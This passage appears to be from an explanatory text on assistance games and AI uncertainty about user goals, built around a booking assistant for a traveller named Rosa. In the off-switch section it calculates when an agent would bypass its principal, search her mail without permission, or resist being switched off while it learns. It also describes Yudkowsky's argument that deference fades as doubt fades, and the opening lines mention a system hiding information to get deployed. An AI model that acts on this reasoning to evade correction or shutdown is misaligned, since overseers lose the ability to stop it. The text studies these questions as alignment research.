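This prediction is definite, but it depends on the bottom level. If the system instead believed that the human expects random reports, it would expect to be deployed whatever it said, since 0.4 is more than 0, and so it would have no reason to hide anything.

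The system in this example pursues deployment for its own sake, so it isn't an assistance game, but the method also covers players who share a payoff. Two views would be enough to describe a literal Rosa whose assistant is certain she is teaching.

### What a designer can choose

Some mismatches show up in the record of Rosa's choices. Over 40 tickets, a literal assistant that is sure she wants the lowest price expects about 18 slow trains and 18 coaches. If it sees 4 and 32 instead, she may be teaching. A pedagogic assistant expects about 32 of one kind, so an even split suggests that she isn't teaching. Rosa may reveal a wrong belief about the assistant by handing over the bookings too early or by continuing to demonstrate what it has already learned.

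The literal reading is the easiest to compute, and it limits the damage when people don't teach. But the robot learns more slowly with it, and in cases like the block example, a person can't make herself understood. The share of people who must teach before the pedagogic reading does better depends on the task. It is one in seven in the block example, about 26 per cent in the cooking task if people are noisy and the robot expects noise, and 63 per cent for Rosa's single ticket. These figures assume that teachers teach as the model predicts, and the grid experiments show that they may not.

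An assistant that mixes the literal and pedagogic readings can find out whether Rosa is teaching. Suppose it starts with even odds that she is, then sees her choose nine slow trains, nine coaches and two fast trains. It now favours a literal Rosa who wants the lowest price over a Rosa who avoids coaches by about 7,500 to 1. The purely pedagogic assistant is still at its prior odds of 3.5 to 1. But the mixture has to include the way she really behaves. When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model, which predicted the real teachers much better, its inferences about the reward did not improve.

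They also show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. Their example compares two models on nine observations, three from people with one objective and six from people with another. The first model makes the behaviour four times as probable as the second does, yet with even prior odds it gives the true objectives a joint probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the second. The reversal comes from the prior. With prior odds of one to two, which match the data, the first model gives the true objectives the higher probability, 0.148 against 0.128. A designer should therefore test how well a model of the person recovers known objectives, not only how well it predicts choices.

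Modelling the person's beliefs about the agent is the most demanding choice. The number of nested beliefs grows quickly, and Callaghan and colleagues kept their learner practical by using the nested model only to track beliefs, not to compute an optimal plan. The learner also has to interrupt people to correct them, and if it has misjudged what they believe, the correction may confuse them. But this approach can correct mistakes that neither the literal nor the pedagogic reading represents, such as when Rosa teaches well but stops too soon.

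Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human side instead, by building robots that are easier to teach. The cooking results support this, since the person's behaviour made most of the difference there. For Rosa, the first step could be to add a notice to the booking screen saying that the assistant takes every purchase at face value, and a button to tell it she never wants a coach.

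## Testing what a trained model is unsure about

Every calculation about Rosa's assistant so far began with a prior that someone had written down. A large language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then to follow instructions, has no written prior. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, but none of them is labeled "probability that Rosa wants to save money". We have to infer how sure the model is from indirect signs, such as how its choices change with evidence, what probabilities it states, how much its answers vary, or whether it asks questions. Any of these signs can look reassuring for reasons unrelated to how sure the model is.

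### How well models learn from a traveller's choices

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test that closely resembles Rosa's case. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller and a model see three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. The model recommends one, and the traveller then reveals which one she wanted. For each feature, a traveller may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, and there are 624 possible travellers.

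With only 624 candidates, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers built a learner that does this, starting with equal probabilities for all candidates, and used its accuracy as the upper limit. After each round, they tested every system on 100 new sets of flights.

The exact learner chose the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing gives 33 per cent. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, went from 45 to 58, so after five rounds it was where the exact learner had been after one. Giving models 30 rounds or telling them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. People who played the assistant's part for 48 of the travellers went from 39 to 47 per cent. (All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.)

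Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the right flight. In the other, it recommended whatever the exact learner would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the first and the fifth round:

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the exact learner's guesses |
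|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 37 | 50, 61 | 57, 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36, 38 | 48, 62 | 57, 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 37 | 43, 53 | 55, 68 |

Training on the exact learner's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. An assistant that recommends the right flight before it has seen enough evidence is relying on information the model doesn't have, while the exact learner's guess reflects what the evidence supports so far. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training examples. Gemma's score rose from 37 to 66 per cent on hotel recommendations and from 54 to 73 per cent on a web shop with real products.

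In a test, a model that has learned nothing about Rosa can seem to know her well if her preferences are typical. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The untrained models did well with them from the first round but never improved. The researchers attribute this to people's preferences being fairly predictable. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a shortcut of this kind, in which a model assumes that everyone wants the cheapest option.

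Every system did worse with people than with simulated travellers, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. With people, the models trained on the exact learner's guesses did better than the exact learner. The exact learner only checks whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice, so a careless choice can mislead it.

### Reading the belief inside the network

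A model can make the same recommendations as a Bayesian learner without holding anything like a posterior. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to the Gemma models from the flight experiment. These probes are simple linear formulas that estimate the exact learner's probabilities from the network's internal activity. They worked from the middle layers on in both trained versions, and were more accurate in the one trained on guesses. They recovered practically nothing from the untrained model.

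A probe can recover a belief that the model doesn't use, so the researchers tested whether changing the belief changed the model's recommendation. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the traveller had, say, a clear preference for low prices, mixed this average into the activity for a new conversation, and checked whether the recommendation changed in the same cases as the exact learner's would have. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77 and the version trained on right answers scored 0.52, where 0.5 means the intervention is uninformative. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer had any effect.

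They also fed each model's decoded belief into the exact learner's decision formula. This raised agreement with the exact learner only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the version trained on guesses, but from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other version, so that model held information about the traveller that it failed to use. A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief or from poor use of a correct one, and testing only the recommendations won't show which.

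This method needs access to the network. Fitting the probes also requires an exact posterior to compare with, which nobody can compute for most real tasks.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to test what a model is unsure about is to ask it. Qiu and colleagues had simulated travellers ask models questions such as how much price mattered to the traveller, on a scale of 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from the models' answers were generally better than the ones the models gave directly.

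*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compares a model's stated beliefs with another possible measure of its uncertainty, the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer. In the paper's puzzle, a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out of 24. The model's average confidence, measured by word probabilities, was 97 per cent, but it was right only 53 per cent of the time. When the researchers separately asked it for a probability for each piece, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The stated probabilities were still a weak guide to individual mistakes. Given one right and one wrong placement, the right one had the higher stated probability 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

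The stated doubt of three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, rose as the instructions became vaguer. With over-specified instructions, the models made no errors, but their stated doubt had an entropy of 1.29 nats, equivalent to being evenly undecided between about four pieces. With vague instructions, it was equivalent to 16 pieces, and the error rate reached 77 per cent. When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 per cent, but the stated doubt hardly changed. The models' stated doubt reflected vague wording much better than the presence of a second object that fitted the wording. Rosa's assistant would make a similar mistake if it noticed that "the usual train" is vague but overlooked that a new coach now fits the description too.

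Other work suggests that a model's stated confidence may not be a probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites evidence that models can't report their confidence in a way that satisfies basic axioms of probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) attributes stated confidence more to how firmly a model has settled on an answer than to whether the answer is right.

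Irrelevant evidence can remove doubt too. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 leading models on questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether an asset would close higher. The models committed to an answer 6.5 per cent of the time, but 54 per cent of the time when an authoritative-looking panel of indicators appeared beside the question. A panel containing nothing true had as much effect as a factual one. Further training on 540 made-up cases about dice and coins reduced a small model's rate of committing to an answer to zero on the 40 original cases. A model that refused every question would also score zero, so the test has to include questions that have an answer.

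### Counting how often the answers agree

Another approach is to give the model the same request many times and see how much the answers vary. This measures how stable the model's answer is, which differs from how well it understands the request. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026), a study of models that turn operators' requests into network settings, found that agreement among answers was useful for ranking risky outputs but poorly calibrated, because it can't detect errors a model makes consistently.

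Ambiguous requests can even make the answers *more* uniform. If Rosa asks for "a good train to the office" and the model always takes "good" to mean "cheap", all 100 sampled answers will suggest slow trains. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found this pattern in tests of question answering. Models settled on an arbitrary reading, and measures based on word probabilities or agreement between answers then showed less uncertainty for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong. Stated confidence did better for some models.

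An older remedy, from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), is to write several clarified versions of the request, have the model answer each, and measure how much the answers differ. For Rosa, "a cheap train" and "a quick train" lead to different tickets, which reveals the doubt about what she wants. If nobody writes "a train with free seats", the method misses that possibility, just as the assistant did when its list of objectives didn't include it.

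### Whether the model asks

Doubt helps Rosa most when it leads the model to ask her a question, and it is easy to work out when asking is worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that the right ticket is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the model gives its best guess probability $p$, booking at once is worth $p$ on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the model should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.9. At $p = 0.63$, booking without asking loses 0.27 in expected value.

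This separates calibration from coherence. The assistant's 0.63 is calibrated if guesses made with that confidence are right 63 per cent of the time, and its action is coherent with the 0.63 if it asks. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a chess variant with hidden information, points out that a model can have either property without the other. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it, even when the researchers attach severe penalties to mistakes.

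Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the gap between recognising that a question is ambiguous and asking for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When they had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5 per cent of the time, and even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates partly reflect a general tendency to answer "ambiguous".

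In the puzzle experiments, newer models asked for clarification more often, but still rarely. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5 per cent of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7 per cent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews further tests in which models showed the same tendency. In one, ten models asked too little, and this got worse as the conversation went on. In another, models that had to use software tools tended to invent missing details.

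A low rate of questions doesn't reveal whether the model has no doubt or merely hides it. A high rate can mislead as well, since a model that always asks will pass any test made up of ambiguous requests. How researchers construct the test therefore matters:

- *ClarEval* (2026) starts with 750 clear programming tasks and makes each of them ambiguous in three ways, for instance by deleting the goal and leaving only the context. This gives 2,250 cases in which the missing information is known.
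- *Ambig-DS* (2026) gives a data-analysis agent two columns that could both be the one to predict. The agent may ask one question or none, and a helper that knows the right column answers only what the agent literally asked.
- *AgentAbstain* pairs each case in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act.

Researchers can also train models to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewarded a model for how much the answer to its question would help and for asking when a request was ambiguous. The model asked useful questions too rarely when trained with only the first reward, and asked often but less productively with only the second. During training, though, another model played the user, had full information about what the user wanted, and always cooperated. Rosa, by contrast, might misunderstand the question or not have made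 up her mind.

If the model doesn't ask, the person has to notice the problem. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded puzzle moves together with the model's usual message. People accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece and an expression of doubt on the wrong moves, people accepted only 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones. But the researchers had used the known answers to decide where to express doubt. When they used the model's own stated uncertainty instead, people deferred to the hedges without getting better at judging the moves, and the hedges could do more harm than good.

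### One reward model for many people

Developers usually collect comparisons of answers from many raters rather than one person. They fit a reward model that assigns a number to each possible answer, then train the assistant to score highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually treats disagreement among raters as noise.

Suppose 10,000 travellers each choose once between the slow, cheap train and the fast, expensive one. Sixty per cent want to save money, 40 per cent want to save time, and nobody makes mistakes. The reward model fits a single gap in value $U$ to these choices, using the formula for a noisily rational person:

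$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)} = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U = \beta \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41\,\beta$$

The reward model describes a person who slightly prefers the slow train and errs 40 per cent of the time. With 10,000 choices, the standard error of the gap is only 0.02 $\beta$, so the estimate is about 20 standard errors above zero. The model therefore has almost no uncertainty about this person's preference, even though no such person exists. An assistant that maximises this reward books the slow train for everybody, which is the wrong choice for 40 per cent of them.

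More evidence about an individual wouldn't help. Ten fast tickets in a row from Rosa would have a probability of about one in 10,000 under this model, but the model includes no hypothesis on which she differs from the other raters, so it is misspecified in the sense of the earlier section on learning. The comparisons also don't measure how much is at stake for each rater. If the slow train harms each time-saver five times as much as it helps each money-saver, booking it for everyone does harm on balance, even though the votes are still 60 to 40 in its favor.

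Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single value. A wide range can reveal hidden context, and a developer can then avoid answers that some people would find very bad.

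How much the data can reveal depends on how developers collect them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall split. They can't show whether it comes from noise, from stable differences, or from people who had no preference and had to choose anyway. Here are four populations that all produce 60 per cent slow trains:

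| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with herself | Would answer "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the slow train, with 40% errors | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% save money, 40% save time, no errors | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds save money, one third save time, 20% errors | 48% | 32% | 0% |
| 20% save money, 80% don't care and toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

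Asking the same people twice quickly distinguishes the first two rows. Under the first row, the chance that 20 raters would all repeat their first answers is about two in a million. Saravanan and colleagues prove in general that the gap between the two middle columns exactly measures stable disagreement, and that letting raters abstain reveals the missing preferences. They assume that a person's two answers are independent apart from her stable taste, and they tested the method only on synthetic data. Real raters may remember their first answers, which would make noise look like stable taste.

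### When several reward models agree

A developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This measures how much the result depends on chance differences in training. It would not help the travellers, because ten reward models, each fitted to a separate sample of 10,000 choices, would all put the gap within a few hundredths of 0.41 $\beta$ and recommend the slow train.

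In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied assistants that learn to exploit errors in their reward model. Averaging over several reward models reduced the problem. It helped more when each model was pretrained from a different random starting point than when the models differed only in the final stage of training. But some errors remained because all the reward models made them.

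If five models each judge an answer good or bad, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time independently of the others, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 59,000 cases. If a shared flaw also makes all five wrong together on 5 per cent of answers, a unanimous verdict is wrong 8 per cent of the time, even though the models agree at least as often as before.

Later work gives reasons to expect reward models to share flaws. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in reward models to the language models they are built from. To save computing power, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) built ten reward models on one frozen language model of about two billion parameters and trained only their final layers, 20,480 parameters in all. If the shared model doesn't represent something about an answer, none of the ten can take it into account,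 and their agreement won't show that anything is missing.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) replaces reward models with language models that grade answers against written criteria. Combining several judges reduced the biases specific to individual judges, but not the biases they shared. The method also discards the answers the judges disagree on most, and the paper warns that this could remove cases where one judge spotted a safety problem that the others missed.

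### Building the belief in

The alternative is to design a system that must output its belief about the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistance game in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The assistant has to help a person build a particular house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer candidate objectives.

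A standard learning method failed at this because a wrong guess about the house lowers the reward as much as a right one raises it, so the assistant learned early on to build next to nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing from acting. Their network predicts the probability of each type of block at every position and also predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to evaluate sequences of moves and picks a promising one.

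The assistant also needs a model of the person, so the researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions. Real people finished 25 per cent of a house in three minutes. In the same time, simulated builders that maximised their reward finished about 80 per cent, and those that only imitated the recordings finished about 9 per cent. The researchers trained the assistant with builders that combined imitation and planning, which finished 26 per cent.

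They compared it with two assistants that imitate the usual training of language models. One continued whatever it expected the person to do, and the other also learned from recordings of a human expert assistant. The results with the simulated builder were:

| Assistant | Builder's own actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Continues the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
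| Also copies a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house several times with different helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the assistant that copied a human 1.7, and a real human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. It also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

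An examiner can read the network's beliefs directly and check them, for example by taking every position to which it gave a 70 per cent chance of stone and counting how many should have been stone. The network learned to make these predictions, so they can be wrong. Its prior comes from a collection of houses, so it may confidently help build a house when the player wants a ship. The researchers suggest extending the method to chat assistants, with written task descriptions as the possible goals and a language model simulating the user. The assistant's certainty would then depend on how well those descriptions and the simulated user match real people.

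### Checking a claim that a model "knows what the user wants"

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) recalls a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that researchers should credit a model with a belief only if it meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A single confident statement meets none of them. For a booking model that supposedly knows what Rosa wants, an examiner could proceed as follows:

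1. Write down the rival objectives that the claim excludes, with a situation that separates each pair.
2. Run simulated users with known objectives, including odd ones such as a love of long flights, and compare the model with an exact learner after every round. High accuracy that never rises suggests a good guess about people in general.
3. Record the model's stated probabilities, the spread of its answers and its action at the same moment. Add a second option that fits the request, which should raise its doubt, and then an impressive but irrelevant table, which shouldn't lower it.
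4. Use matched requests in which a missing detail does or doesn't change the best action, and vary the cost of a mistake. The model should ask more as mistakes become more expensive, and only where the detail matters.
5. If a reward model stands behind the claim, ask some raters twice, let them abstain, and compare reward models with different pretraining.
6. Repeat the test with real people. If the network is open to inspection, change its internal belief and see whether the recommendation follows.

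The tests so far concern what the model believes about Rosa's objective, which is the bottom level of the belief hierarchy. Poelitz and colleagues' study of 210 people looks at what people believe about the model's choice. None of these tests measures what a trained language model believes Rosa believes about it. The card-sorting learner in the previous section had such beliefs because its designers wrote them in. Probes can't yet find such beliefs in a language model, because fitting a probe requires knowing the right answer. The exact learner in the flight task can't supply that answer, since it has beliefs only about preferences.

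Transparency and Credit, the two conditions for complete information between one agent and one principal, are therefore untested in these models, and so is everything above them in the hierarchy. We also don't know which belief a model would give up first after something it had considered impossible happened. A first test could use two simulated users with the same objective and the same purchases, one of whom has seen the assistant's notes about her. An assistant that keeps track of what its user believes about it would tell its conclusions only to the user who hasn't seen the notes.

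## What the agent does when little doubt is left

Suppose Rosa's assistant has passed every test and is nearly sure what she wants. She may still want to overrule it or switch it off. Letting her do so would be deference, which means leaving a decision to the principal when the agent could act on its own estimate. The standard model of this choice is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016.

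### What asking first is worth

The agent has a plan whose value to the principal is $U$. She knows $U$, while the agent has only probabilities for it. It can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once and bypass her, which yields $U$;
- announce the plan and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches the agent off, for 0;
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Rosa and the assistant receive the same payoff. Suppose the assistant plans to cancel Rosa's season ticket and buy single tickets instead. This is worth 10 to her, or −50 if she needs the season ticket for something the assistant doesn't know about. The assistant gives that second case probability $p$.

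Acting at once is worth $10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$ on average, or 4 if $p$ is 0.1. A perfectly rational Rosa would allow the plan when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −50, so waiting is worth $10(1-p)$, or 9.

In general, a rational principal turns every $U$ into $\max(U, 0)$, because she allows only plans that are good for her. An agent that doesn't ask has to choose between acting and switching itself off before it knows $U$, so it gets the better of the two averages. The gain from waiting is therefore

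$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

This gain is never negative. For every value of $U$, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is strictly positive if the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

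For the season ticket, the gain is $50p$ as long as $p$ is below 1/6. Above that, the assistant would otherwise switch itself off, and the gain is $10(1-p)$. The gain peaks at about 8.3, when $p$ is 1/6, and falls to zero as $p$ does. The gain can fall much faster than the agent's doubt. If the assistant's belief about $U$ is normally distributed with a mean of 10, the gain is 0.83 for a standard deviation of 10, 0.04 for a standard deviation of 5, and about one ten-millionth for a standard deviation of 2.

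All this holds only if the agent treats the principal's decision as evidence about $U$. If the agent believed the off switch was pressed at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of $E[U]$ and 0, which is never more than the larger of the two.

An agent can still be uncertain about $U$ when it is certain of the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot may know exactly what a person wants but not know some fact that she knows. The assistant might be certain that Rosa wants to save money and still not know that her employer refunds the season ticket, so it has a reason to ask.

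### When the principal makes mistakes

Now suppose Rosa decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $0.95 \times 10(1-p) - 0.05 \times 50p = 9.5 - 12p$.

| Probability $p$ that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait for a faultless Rosa | Wait for a Rosa who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 | 7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.38 |
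| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 9.49 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Waiting and acting are equally good at $p = 0.5/48$, or about 1.04 per cent. Below that, the assistant cancels the season ticket without giving Rosa a chance to object. If $p$ is zero and Rosa makes no mistakes, the two options are equally good unless asking has any downside, in which case acting is better.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes a normally distributed belief and a particular formula for human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. They represent a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and show that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers. Let $g$ be the average value of a good plan and $h$ the average harm of a bad one. Let $f$ be the probability that the principal stops a good plan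 and $m$ the probability that she lets a bad one through. The agent prefers acting to waiting when

$$(1-p)\,f\,g \;>\; p\,(1-m)\,h$$

The left side is the value lost if she stops good plans, and the right side is the harm she would prevent. (The formulas printed in the paper mix up some subscripts, so this version follows from its definitions.) For the season ticket at $p = 0.01$, the left side is 0.495 and the right side is 0.475, so the assistant slightly prefers to act.

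Rosa's false alarms affect the threshold far more than the bad plans she misses. If she lets through half of all bad plans instead of 5 per cent, the threshold rises only from 1.04 to 1.96 per cent. If she instead cuts her false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it falls from 1.04 to 0.21 per cent. If she never stopped a good plan, the assistant would never have a reason to bypass her, however many bad plans she missed. Using the usual formula for noisy rationality lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.99 per cent. Under that formula, someone who wrongly stops a plan worth 10 in 5 per cent of cases would almost never allow one worth −50.

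Bypassing the human is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the agent's own estimates of $p$, $f$ and $m$, so an assistant that wrongly puts $p$ at one in a million will bypass Rosa as readily as one whose estimate is correct.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the agent more doubtful than the evidence warrants. If the real $p$ is 0.1 per cent and the assistant always assumes 10 per cent, it always waits and gets 9.49 instead of 9.94. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the value of the game was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Adding doubt to make the robot wait reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

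Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the stage in which the machine learns. A person first sends it a set of her choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter, and it estimates her utility function from them. It can then introduce a new recipe, keep the old one or let her decide. Her choices contain random noise. As in their paper on incomplete preferences, the machine defers to such a person only if it is uncertain about her utility, though uncertainty alone is not enough. They add that a machine without uncertainty would not defer even if its single estimate were wrong.

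Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 such cases, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only the most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three others tracked their uncertainty more or less precisely, and all sometimes deferred, at similar rates. If sending messages carries a penalty, a machine without uncertainty doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational person. The proofs assume that the machine's prior is common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

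### Learning instead of deferring

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn more only by waiting for the principal's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give it a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. Suppose the assistant could search Rosa's mail to find out whether she needs her season ticket. At $p = 0.1$, doing so is worth 9 minus any loss from the search itself, while waiting for a Rosa who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 8.3. The assistant does better by bypassing her if that loss is less than 0.7.

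Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this into a general objection to basing deference on doubt. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely and starts to pursue one of them. The AI then sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and concludes that it picked the wrong function.

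For Rosa, let the three objectives be saving money, saving time and getting a seat. The assistant has been buying the cheapest tickets when she reaches for the switch, so it now assigns a probability of one half each to saving time and getting a seat. Suppose the best ticket for her real objective is worth 10, a ticket chosen for a wrong objective is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 5. Without the assistant, she would find a ticket worth 6.

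| What the assistant can do | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go on saving money | 0 |
| Switch to saving time, or to getting a seat | 5 |
| Buy a compromise ticket | 5 |
| Let Rosa switch it off | 6 |
| Avoid being switched off, find out what she wants, then book | 10, minus the cost of finding out |

Without the last row, the assistant lets Rosa switch it off because she knows her objective and it doesn't, even though it could book better than she can if it did. But the assistant can learn her objective by watching her, so the last row is better still whenever finding out costs less than 4.

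Arbital explains why a designer can't keep the agent deferring by making it believe that its remaining doubt is impossible to resolve. The agent defers only if it expects people's decisions to serve the true objective, whatever it is. But then people must behave differently under different objectives, and the agent can learn from the difference. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to leave the decision to them.

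Once no evidence can resolve its doubt, the agent acts on the average of its remaining candidates, as the office-supplies robot did. If the average

$$\bar U = \sum_i P(U_i)\,U_i$$

is far from what people want, the agent has the same reason to resist correction as any other agent with a wrong fixed objective. It also has a reason to resist changes to its prior, or to the rule by which it learns, since a different rule would lead it to pursue something other than $\bar U$.

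An agent that foresees it will learn its principal's objectives may have a reason to protect itself from being switched off while it is still quite unsure of them. Suppose the assistant expects to book 200 more trips for Rosa. If she switches it off, they are worth $200 \times 6 = 1{,}200$. If it stays on and gets the first 20 wrong while it learns, they are worth $180 \times 10 = 1{,}800$. It could get 79 wrong and the trips would still be worth more than if she had switched it off.

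Arbital suggests research into an agent that believes its reasoning about its objective will go wrong, even after it takes this belief into account, and that people would do better. The entry compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. According to the entry, nobody had turned the comparison into a working design as of 2017.

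### Replies to the objection

The table doesn't explain why Rosa reaches for the switch. If she were faultless and knew that the assistant was about to learn her objective, she would leave the assistant on and get 10 instead of 6. So one of them is wrong about the other, and an assistant that has ruled out being wrong about Rosa will conclude that she is making a mistake.

Defenders of assistance games therefore argue that the objection is about the prior. If the true objective is among the agent's candidates and the agent updates correctly, then it is right to stay on when it expects shutdown to leave the person worse off, because its expectation is justified and staying on serves her. Staying on does harm only if the prior excludes the true objective. On this view, developers still have to find a good prior, and in practice they may select systems more for acting effectively than for holding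 accurate beliefs.

Many researchers who take the objection seriously think this reply concedes the point. They want a correctable agent because they doubt that anyone will find a good enough prior, or that behaviour alone can identify human values. They hoped uncertainty would protect people from mistakes in the prior, but it doesn't. The assistant in the earlier example put the odds at a trillion to one that Rosa wanted to save money, when she wanted a seat. Its doubt would be far below the 1 per cent threshold, so it would treat her objection as a false alarm.

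Others accept that deference ends and see nothing wrong with it. They argue that any rational agent will sometimes conclude that a person is confused, and that an agent that understands a person's values at least as well as she does should treat her corrections only as evidence. In the season-ticket example, when Rosa can make mistakes, an assistant that is rightly certain loses 0.5 on average each time it waits for her. But an assistant that is wrongly certain would calculate the same loss, and as the section on complete information showed, examining its beliefs would not reveal whether it is right.

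Stuart Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell describes an agent that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that would get people 99.9 per cent of the value, they would probably still do much better than they would on their own.

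Russell also applies the off-switch game to Yudkowsky's extra option, "keep observing", which he treats as a plan in itself. If the agent is unsure whether the person would allow it, for example because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it should ask. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the agent continuing.

Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that under any learning rule anyone can now state, the average objective when the agent stops would be far from human values. A perfect learning rule would produce an agent that never needs correction, but that agent would still refuse it, so if the designers had left out a line of code, it wouldn't let them put it back.

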